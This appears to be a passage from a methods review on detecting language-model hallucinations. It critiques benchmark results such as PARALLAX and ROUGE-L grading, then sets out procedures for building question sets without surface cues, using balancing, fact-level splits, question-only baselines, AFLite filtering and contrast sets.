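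When Llama wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to the loss of the cue in the prewritten answers. That probably explains a large part of the drop, but the new answers also needed new labels, and the researchers don't say in their preprint how they obtained them. Mistakes a model makes on its own may also be harder to detect than the ones ChatGPT made on request.

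SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval is puzzling, because if the label is so clear from the text alone, a trained probe should be able to pick it up too.

### Contradictions in the PARALLAX results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most detectors perform near chance once the cues are gone, and that only SAPLMA and DRIFT are reliable exceptions, but results in their table contradict parts of this conclusion.

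The paper states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. The 0.78 matters more because it is too high to be a chance result, even with only 100 test items. If it is correct, RAGTruth isn't the unsolved benchmark the paper describes. If it is a mistake, other entries may also be wrong.

On HaluBench, the text control scores about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the table. The paper probably used the higher value, since its separate check of the best results puts DRIFT 0.144 above the control, which fits scores of 0.915 for DRIFT and 0.771 for the control. So HaluBench has a substantial text cue too. DRIFT still closes 63% of the gap between the control and a perfect score, though a trained text classifier might score higher than the control and leave a smaller gap to close.

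Methods other than SAPLMA and DRIFT also do well on HaluBench. A probe called HaMI, which isn't in the table above, scored 0.87.

Several other figures don't match:

- DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table and 0.89 in the check of the best results.
- A method that trains on deliberately corrupted answers scores 0.54 on HaluEval in one table and 0.97 in another.
- DRIFT scores 0.915 on HaluBench in the main results, but 0.804 in a table of transfers between datasets, where it also trained and was tested on HaluBench.
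- The text control supposedly explains 81% of the variation in scores on the prewritten sets. This can't be true of the scores in the main table, because the control has one value per dataset, while the methods range from 0.43 to 1.00 on HaluEval alone.

The preprint therefore supports a general warning about prewritten answers better than it supports any ranking of detectors.

### Who wrote the answers in RAGTruth and HaluBench

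A more basic problem is that the models in the PARALLAX experiment didn't write the RAGTruth answers that the labels describe. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected the 17,790 answers in *RAGTruth* from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. Two people annotated each answer, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a later set of annotated answers from Llama 3 8B, which isn't among the 12 models either.

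With the existing labels, Llama 3.3 70B can be tested on this dataset either by reading the old answers, which are then prewritten, or by writing new ones. The old labels don't apply to new answers, so a detector should score near 0.5 on them, however good it is. Valid labels for new answers would require new annotation, and the preprint reports none.

So mismatched labels could explain the low RAGTruth scores as easily as a missing signal could. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B, which wrote some of the RAGTruth answers itself. Their regression scored at least 0.64 within each task, clearly better than DRIFT's 0.47. Having more training examples may also have helped, since an 80/20 split of the 500 items in PARALLAX leaves only 400 for training.

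The task cue that Dubanowska and colleagues found in RAGTruth is probably absent from PARALLAX. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, with 153 items in one class and 347 in the other. If the 153 are the hallucinations, they make up 31% of the sample, which is close to the rates that Niu and colleagues report for question answering (29%) and summaries (30%), and far from the 69% for text written from structured data.

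HaluBench doesn't fit the description of freely generated answers either. Its developers created some of its hallucinated examples by slightly changing the meaning of existing responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list a single sample, with exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers, for all 12 models, which would be very unlikely if each model had written its own answers. They also report a HaluBench score of 0.97 for their answer-expectation method, which they say requires prewritten answers.

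The models most likely read HaluBench's existing answers. If so, the 0.91 for DRIFT and SAPLMA would show that a probe can tell accurate answers from altered ones as the model reads them. This is useful for checking text, but it is weak evidence that the probes can detect when a model is making something up.

The format of HaluEval's prompts is unclear. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that each prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, and a diagram shows the two labeled as such. In *aiXamine* (2025), which uses HaluEval to test the safety of language models, each prompt contains only one of the two answers. If PARALLAX's prompts included labeled answers, its near-perfect scores would reflect how the experiment presented the dataset, and other studies that use HaluEval might not have the same problem.

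### Grading by shared words

Having the model write its own answers avoids the problems of prewritten ones, but somebody or something must then grade them. A common method is ROUGE-L, a measure originally developed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Let c be the length of this sequence, n the number of words in the answer and k the number in the reference. Then

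precision = c / n, recall = c / k, and ROUGE-L = 2c / (n + k)

where the last expression is the F1 score of the other two. Many studies of hallucination detection count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of how this goes wrong. In one, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies that it was "written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", in a sentence of 12 words. The reference is "1813", so c and k are both 1, and the extra words lower the score to 2/13, or 0.15, which fails. In general, an answer that contains the whole reference passes only if n is at most about 5.7 times k, so with a one-word reference, a right answer of six or more words is marked wrong.

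ROUGE-L can also accept a wrong answer. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because one of the two words matches. A correct synonym, such as "elevation" for the reference "relief", scores zero.

The study compared ROUGE-L with a model judge, GPT-4o mini, which is given the question, the reference and the answer. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the question sets NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD (without its passages). When the prompt contained no examples, the judge marked 39.0% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, but ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% correct. The prompt asked for brief answers, but the models often gave longer ones.

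Most of Mistral's correct answers were therefore mislabeled. Long answers were the most likely to fail, so any detector whose score rises or falls with length has an unfair advantage.

### How far the detectors fell

The table shows AUROCs on NQ-Open for the same answers under both kinds of label. Perplexity is computed on the model's own answer. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states differ between repeated answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions they spread over.

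| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Answer length is the best detector in the table for both models when ROUGE-L labels the answers. Semantic entropy is the best for both when the judge labels them, although it was last for Mistral with ROUGE-L labels. So the choice of labels affects both which method seems best and how well it seems to work.

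The study's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score on Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the loss divided by the lower score, and the loss is 31% of the starting score. A comparison with 0.5, the score for guessing, is more informative, and it shows that perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing.

Inaccurate labels can lower a good detector's score as well as raise a poor one's, so not every score dropped under the judge. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's scores were slightly higher under the judge than under ROUGE-L for perplexity (0.725 against 0.715) and semantic entropy (0.760 against 0.751). On TriviaQA, the semantic entropy score rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

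Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt reduced the problem. With them, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% under ROUGE-L and 29.2% under the judge, and the two sets of labels gave more similar AUROCs. But Mistral's accuracy was still 20.9% under ROUGE-L and 35.8% under the judge, so a better prompt doesn't reliably fix the problem.

The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The repetition can hardly have given the detector new information about the facts.

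None of the AUROCs in the study's tables is below 0.5, even for detectors that seem to have no signal, so the researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that would have fallen below it. This could matter for perplexity, which rose with length for Llama (correlation 0.84) but fell with length for Mistral (−0.42). A user without labels can't know whether a high or a low score indicates a hallucination.

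### Is the model judge better?

The main evidence for the judge is a comparison with three people who graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's precision was 0.736, and ROUGE-L's was 0.401. Elsewhere, the study describes ROUGE-L's precision as high, which must be a mistake.

The recall figures are also doubtful. Both methods have a recall of 0.957, but according to an appendix, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed. If the methods disagreed on all 200 answers, exactly one of them would be right about each answer, and their recalls would add up to 1. Either the sample included many cases of agreement or some of the figures are wrong.

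The sample was chosen from cases where the two methods disagree, so it can't show how often either one errs in ordinary use. But the examples of correct sentences that fail because they are long are convincing on their own, and the formula shows that such failures are unavoidable.

Other automatic measures weren't clearly better than ROUGE-L. The researchers tested how well five measures ranked answers the judge marked right above those it marked wrong. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L did best for both models, with AUROCs of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, reached 0.769 and 0.730. ROUGE-L's strong ranking suggests that part of its problem is the fixed cutoff of 0.3, which a sentence-length answer can't reach when the reference is one word.

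A model judge can have its own biases. Regrading ConfabQA, for example, shifted the probes' margins by several points. A model judge still seems the better choice for short answers if people check a random sample of its grades.

### Answer length under better labels

Answer length still helps identify wrong answers under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. With five examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, which is higher than perplexity (0.635), about the same as Eigenscore (0.694) and somewhat lower than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the spread of lengths over ten answers scored higher than the length of one answer (0.751 against 0.671), but lower than semantic entropy (0.773) and perplexity (0.784).

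Some of the more elaborate detectors may be measuring length indirectly. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. eRank tends to rise with length because the hidden states of n tokens can't spread over more than n dimensions, so longer answers can get higher scores.

*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that wrong answers are longer because a model adds explanations to keep them coherent and because one error leads to others. The type of question could also explain part of the difference, since a question that calls for a year may be easier and get a shorter answer than one that calls for a reason. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't do this.

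Answer length can also affect hallucination prediction, even though it happens before the answer exists. If a question's wording influences how long the answer will be, and the grader penalizes long answers, then the wording predicts the label. A probe at the end of the question and a question-only baseline can both learn this cue. Filtering questions by topic wouldn't remove it.

### Surnames that predict a birthplace

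A detector may fail because of what the model has learned, even when the labels are accurate and the answers are similar in length. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this with invented people so that they could control every fact in the training data.

The researchers generated 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. A number ρ between 0 and 1 set how strongly surnames predicted the attributes. With probability ρ, the surname determined the attribute, much as surnames ending in "kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. Otherwise, the computer picked the attribute at random.

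They then trained small language models on 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000 people and set the other 10,000 people aside for testing. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the first 10,000. The detectors included perplexity, several measures of uncertainty in the next word, a score based on attention, and a linear probe.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all of them got much worse as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

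At ρ = 0, a model has no basis for guessing a stranger's birth city, so its probabilities are spread over many cities. It is much more certain about people it has learned about, and a detector can use the difference. At ρ = 0.9, with 100 possible cities, the surname alone gives the right city about 90% of the time, so the model is confident about strangers too.

Training the models to say "I don't know" didn't solve the problem. As ρ rose, they refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and recalled fewer facts about the people they were trained on. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only about 1 billion parameters.

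### Entities that often appear together

Real training data has no known value of ρ, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question is associated with an answer. They asked each model every question in SimpleQA ten times and took its most common answer. They then extracted the names and other entities from the question and from that answer, and counted the articles in which each appeared:

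J = (articles with both) / (articles with at least one)

If the question's entity appears in 40 articles, the answer appears in 60, and 20 articles contain both, then 80 articles contain at least one of them, and J is 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by J.

The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. As J rose, they rated their own confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave the same answer more often across the ten attempts. Wang and colleagues report that this happens even when the answer is wrong. But the averages they plot seem to include correct answers, which could account for part of the increase.

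They also tested the detectors from the surname experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Every detector performed worse as J rose, and in the highest group most were barely better than guessing. The linear probes declined too, so using hidden states did not easily solve the problem.

The decline is consistent with the controlled experiment, but the groups differ in more than association strength. J is low whenever one entity is much more common than the other. If "London" appears in 10,000 articles and an obscure sculptor in 20, J can't exceed 0.002, even if all 20 also mention London. The highest group will therefore contain mostly pairs of similarly common entities, and it may have a different mix of question types. Matching the groups on accuracy and on how common the entities are would strengthen the result.

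J also depends on the model's answer, so an experimenter can't calculate it from the question alone. The same question can fall into different groups for two models that answer it differently.

### A faithful reading of a confident mistake

A detector that reads the model's state accurately can still fail on such questions. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to the same birth city for 100 strangers with the same surname, and is right about 90 of them and wrong about 10. A detector that reports the model's confidence exactly gives all 100 answers the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model has no information that would distinguish the 10 wrong answers, and neither do the surface cues in the questions.

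When a detector scores near chance on a carefully cleaned question set, it may have missed a signal in the model, or the model may have no such signal. Repeated sampling can help distinguish these cases. If the wrong answers are as stable and confident as the right ones, confidence scores and semantic entropy provide little basis for telling them apart. A probe might still find a signal, but there is less reason to expect one.

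Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument using kernel regression, a simplified type of model. The model's inputs fall into two kinds of region. In the first, a visible pattern predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, and in the second, the two labels are equally likely. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model with enough data becomes confident throughout the first kind of region, even about inputs it has never seen. No fixed confidence threshold can then separate facts the model has memorized from its guesses.

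But 99% of those guesses are right, so few count as hallucinations under the definition used here, and a detector that accepts them makes few mistakes. The proof concerns whether confidence reveals that a model has memorized a fact, not whether the answer is wrong. These questions differ most when an association usually holds, as with surnames, because a model can then often guess correctly without having memorized the fact. The harmful cases for a user are the exceptions, such as a person with a Russian surname who was born in Argentina.

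If an association is usually wrong, a detector can do worse than guessing. In PARALLAX, activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the hidden states vary little when the model repeats a popular myth, so the method rates the myth as reliable. Reversing the method's ratings would raise its score to 0.73, but a user would have to know beforehand that the questions were about misconceptions, because the same reversal on HaluBench would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.18.

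## How to build and report a question set with few surface cues

Experimenters who want a high score to be evidence of model-side information have to plan for it before collecting any answers. The steps below are listed in order.

### State the claim and choose the questions

A claim that a detector works is too vague to test unless it specifies the model, the detector, when the detector runs and what it has to beat. For example, a paper could claim that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the end of a short factual question predicts errors better than any classifier that reads only the question.

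The design of the question set depends on what the detector is claimed to do. A within-question test is enough for a detector that chooses among several answers to one question, but not for one that must warn before any answer exists. Fixing the claim and the main measure in advance makes it harder to pick whichever layer or version of the data gives the best result.

Each question should have only one correct answer, because otherwise some correct answers will be labeled wrong. Seo and colleagues found a SimpleQuestions item that asks for a TV action show and whose only accepted answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. The experimenter can drop such a question or add details until only one answer fits. The experimenter should also drop questions of opinion and questions whose answers change over time. These choices limit any claim about the detector to the kinds of question that remain.

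### Collect and grade the model's own answers

The tested model should write the answers, since labels on text from another source don't show what this model gets wrong. The prompt and sampling settings need to stay fixed, because changing them can change the labels.

The grader should compare meanings rather than count shared words, and people should check a random sample of its grades in every topic. A grader that is stricter on history than on science creates a topic cue. Refusals need a separate category so that a probe can't score well just by detecting them.

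### Balance right and wrong answers within each topic and format

The invented model from the first example answered 100 science and 100 history questions, and a detector that used only the topic had an AUROC of 0.75. To remove that cue, the experimenter keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each topic, up to the size of the smaller group.

| Topic | Right | Wrong | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
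|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| History | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 |

There are now 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The topic detector ranks 20 × 30 = 600 of them correctly and 30 × 20 = 600 incorrectly, and it ties on the other 1,300, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Only half of the original 200 questions remain in the set.

The experimenter should randomly choose which 20 of the 80 right science answers to keep, and repeat the analysis with other random choices. Computing the AUROC separately for each topic and averaging the results would also remove the topic's effect from the test score, without discarding any answers. But a probe trained on the unbalanced questions could still have learned little besides topic, so the training questions need balancing as well.

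The experimenter has to balance right and wrong answers within each combination of topic and format, because balancing topic and format separately can still leave a cue. Suppose a model gets every yes/no science question and every open history question right, but every open science question and every yes/no history question wrong. With equal numbers of each kind, half of the answers are right in each topic and in each format, yet a detector could use topic and format together to predict whether each answer is right.

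Fame can be another dimension. If each cell contains only similarly famous names, a detector can't separate right from wrong answers just by recognizing famous people. But every added dimension makes the cells smaller, and if the model gets 95 of a cell's 100 questions right, balancing right and wrong answers leaves only 10 questions.

### A balanced set is balanced for one model

The second invented model had the opposite strengths, with 30% right in science and 80% in history. If it answers the 100 questions that were balanced for the first model, and its mistakes within each topic are unrelated to the first model's, it will get 12 of the 40 science questions and 48 of the 60 history questions right.

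A detector that always ranks history above science then ranks 48 × 28 = 1,344 of the 2,400 pairs correctly and ties on 912. Its AUROC is 0.75, so the topic cue is again as strong as it was originally.

The same thing happens with real models. The older questions in ConfabQA, from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, are nearly balanced for Qwen3-1.7B, but Llama 3.2 3B got most of them right.

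Researchers should publish the full pool of questions, every model's answers and grades, and the code that selects the balanced set, so that anyone testing a new model can redo the selection.

An experimenter can balance one set for two models by keeping, in each cell, equal numbers of questions that only model A gets right and questions that only model B gets right. Each model is then right on exactly half of every cell. This method requires many candidate questions, because models of similar size often get the same ones right, and a third model would still need its own set.

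### Split by fact, then reword

All wordings of a fact belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. If each fact has six wordings and 70% of the questions are assigned to training at random, the chance that a test question has at least one other wording of the same fact in the training data is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. A classifier could then memorize which facts the model fails on, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it works on new facts.

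Near-duplicates need the same treatment, as do questions that share a template if there are enough templates. A domain-disjoint split is stricter, but it tests the separate claim that a detector transfers to new topics.

Rewording the questions helps reduce cues in their phrasing. People should check that each new version keeps the meaning, ideally without seeing the model's answers, since a reader who knows the model failed may look harder for a fault in the question. The model then answers the new versions, and the grader marks the new answers.

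New labels for the reworded questions can upset the balance between right and wrong answers. If science starts with 20 of each and 5 right answers become wrong, it has 15 right and 25 wrong. The experimenter can compare both the old and new scores with both the old and new labels to see what changed, then rebalance the reworded set before calculating the margin.

### Run several baselines and put an interval on the margin

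Question-only baselines should run from weak to strong:

1. a lookup table of the model's accuracy by topic and format
2. word counts
3. a small sentence encoder such as sBERT
4. a large text encoder

The lookup table shows whether the balancing worked, and word counts can reveal which words still predict the label. The encoders can pick up cues that nobody has listed. Each baseline needs the same training questions and as much tuning as the detector. Otherwise, the detector's margin over the baselines may partly reflect its extra training data or tuning.

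To get a 95% interval for the detector's margin over the best baseline, the experimenter draws facts at random with replacement, recalculates both scores on that sample and subtracts the baseline's score from the detector's. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The experimenter draws whole facts, with all their wordings, because results from six wordings of one fact aren't independent.

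Repeating the balancing step with different random choices doesn't give this interval. In one of Kazei's tests, on Llama's answers to obscure questions, the margin ranged from +2.7 to +23.7 percentage points over 30 balanced subsamples. When Kazei resampled individual questions, the interval ran from −3.3 to +11.8. The resampling analysis used a fixed layer and only the word-count baseline, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Llama failed 38 of these questions, and every balanced subsample contained all 38, so the range over subsamples couldn't reflect how much the margin depended on which failures happened to be in the dataset.

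Small sets are a serious objection to balancing. For a detector with no ties and an AUROC near 0.5, the standard error is approximately

√[(a + b + 1) / (12ab)]

where a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The 95% interval is about ±0.08 for the original 200 science and history questions and ±0.11 for the 100 that remain. Narrowing it to ±0.03 takes about 710 answers of each kind. If balancing discards half of the questions, the experimenter has to start with more than 2,800. It is better to do this calculation before collecting questions than to find out later that no realistic margin could have been distinguished from zero.

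### Partial-input baselines

Parts of this procedure come from older research on language datasets, where each label depends only on the text and is therefore the same for every model.

A partial-input baseline is a model trained from scratch and tested on items that have all been cut down to a chosen part. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes this method and applies it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier based on BERT, an early language model, was 88.3% accurate with both sentences and 70.1% accurate with only the second. Guessing would be about 33% accurate.

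A low score proves much less than a high one. Feng and colleagues made an artificial version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "follows", while C and B meant "contradicts". Neither sentence alone predicted the label, but a model could get it from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder case in the real data, where giving the baseline the second sentence plus the last noun of the first raised its accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its previous errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, also warns that a dataset may still contain cues when the score is near chance, and that a high score doesn't identify the cue.

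High scores can be misread too. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On three well-known tests, the models beat always picking the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was 0.33, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

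But shortcuts may not be the whole explanation. Models may also work out the missing question from the options, which is more impressive than spotting an odd style. Balepur and colleagues also had the models guess the question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 science items on which LLaMA-2 chose the right option this way and one of the options answered the guessed question. In 42% of these, the guess had the same meaning as the original question.

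A successful baseline also does not show that a model with the full input relies on the same cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses testing this directly with altered versions of the input, called counterfactuals.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* also recommends reporting losses as well as gains. If a baseline is right on 70 of 100 items and a detector on 74, the detector may have corrected four errors and made no new ones, or corrected 20 and made 16 new ones. The margin is the same, but the detector is a safe replacement for the baseline only in the first case.

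For hallucination prediction, the baseline gets the whole question but has no access to the tested model itself. The experimenter has to retrain it on each model's labels. A high baseline score may reflect only real differences in difficulty between questions. If the detector also uses the answer, one baseline should take the question and answer together, because separate baselines could miss a cue that depends on both, as with the pairs of code words.

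### Adversarial filtering with AFLite

Adversarial filtering removes items that a simple classifier predicts too easily. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a version called AFLite for a set of commonsense puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model to turn every remaining item into a vector.
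2. Fit a linear classifier to a random subset of the vectors and predict the labels of the other items. Repeat this many times (64 for SNLI).
3. Score each item by the share of its predictions that were right. An item that the classifiers predicted 20 times and got right 17 times scores 0.85.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number (10,000 for SNLI), but only those that score at least 0.75.
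5. Go back to step 2, and stop when too few items reach the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

The next table gives accuracy on SNLI in percent. RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT.

| | Original | Random subset for training | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
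| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |

Losing training data explains only a little of RoBERTa's drop. There is also some evidence that the filter removes real shortcuts. Models trained on a larger filtered set did better than models trained on all of SNLI on three tests with misleading overlap between sentences, scoring 46.3% against 28.2% on one of them. But people also did ten points worse on the filtered items, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

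Removing items in several rounds is important because a single round can reverse a surface cue instead of eliminating it. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) uses a simpler method that trains 20 classifiers and drops every item they predict correctly more than 80% of the time. Suppose someone applies this method once to the original science and history questions, giving the classifiers only the topic. The classifiers will predict "right" for science and "wrong" for history, so the filter will remove all 80 right science answers and all 70 wrong history answers. The remaining 20 science answers are all wrong and the remaining 30 history answers are all right, so the topic still predicts every label, but in reverse. Removing a few items at a time and refitting the classifiers after each round avoids this.

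When the labels depend on the model, the experimenter has to rerun the filter for each model. The vectors should come from a separate text encoder that takes only the question as input. If they came from the tested model's hidden states, the filter would remove the questions on which those states best predict errors, making any probe look worse than it is.

A filter can also concentrate labeling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random. The classifiers will usually predict the true label, so the mislabeled items get low scores and the filter keeps them. If it keeps 200 items and 40 are mislabeled, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%.

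Le Bras and colleagues saw the opposite in an artificial dataset, where AFLite removed most of the items whose labels they had flipped. They don't explain why, but the features they had added to create a shortcut may still have predicted the flipped labels. Systematic grading errors could behave the same way. If a grader fails every answer to one type of question, the false labels are easy to predict, and the filter will tend to remove those items. Random errors are more likely to stay, so people should regrade the remaining items.

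A filter also leaves in any cue that its classifiers can't detect. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with vectors from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9%, compared with 62.6% when they filtered with RoBERTa's own vectors. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose creators selected wrong answers to fool a group of simpler classifiers, but which BERT solved easily when given the full input. The final check therefore needs a stronger baseline that wasn't used in the filtering.

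### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of minimally edited versions of one test item, most of them with a different label from the original. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One item is a sentence about an astronaut whose career followed a normal course "once she was picked" by NASA, and the model has to decide which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the answer and keeps almost everything else the same. A model that relies only on a cue both versions share will get at least one of them wrong, because the cue points to the same answer for both.

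The usual measure is consistency, which gives credit for a group only if the model gets every version right. A model with a 90% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would be consistent on 66% of groups of four. Gardner and colleagues found accuracy up to 25% lower on contrast sets than on the original tests. They estimate that one person can produce around 1,000 edited items in about a week. They also warn that contrast sets can expose a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

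An experimenter could write pairs of questions about the same person, such as "When was [name] born?" and "When did [name] die?", and keep the pairs in which the model gets exactly one right. The pairs have to be filtered this way because editing a question doesn't determine whether the model will hallucinate. Both questions in a pair contain the same name, so the person's fame alone can't distinguish the one the model gets right from the one it gets wrong.

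The relation a question asks about can still be a surface cue. If the model usually gets the birth date right and the death date wrong, a detector can do well by relying on the word "born". Having equal numbers of pairs in which only the birth date is right and pairs in which only the death date is right removes that cue. The score is the share of pairs in which the detector ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

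This breaks one of the original rules from Gardner and colleagues, who advise against using a model to choose the edits because the set may then reflect weaknesses peculiar to that model. Here the labels come from the model, so the set has to depend on it to some extent. Writing all the pairs before seeing any answers at least prevents the experimenter from steering the wording towards the model's failures.

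### Report natural and balanced scores

A score on a balanced set leaves out the benefit that a service can get from cues in real questions, so readers need scores on both the original and balanced sets. The topic detector scores 0.75 on the original questions and 0.5 after balancing.

Thresholds should be set on data with the natural mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced set, where half the answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. In a service where only 10% of answers are wrong, 31% of the flagged answers are wrong and the rest are false alarms.

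| Part of the report | What to include |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model version, detector, when it runs and what it has to beat |
| Questions | Sources, rules for dropping questions and the number left after each step |
| Answers | Prompt, sampling settings, number of refusals and agreement between the grader and people |
| Balance | Right and wrong answers in each cell, before and after |
| Split | Number of facts on each side and the rule for grouping paraphrases and near-duplicates |
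| Rewording | Share of versions that keep the meaning, accuracy before and after, and all four AUROCs |
| Baselines | Every question-only score, with other language models in a separate column |
| Result | AUROC and margin with 95% intervals, on the natural and balanced sets |
| Materials | Full question pool, all answers and grades, and the selection code |
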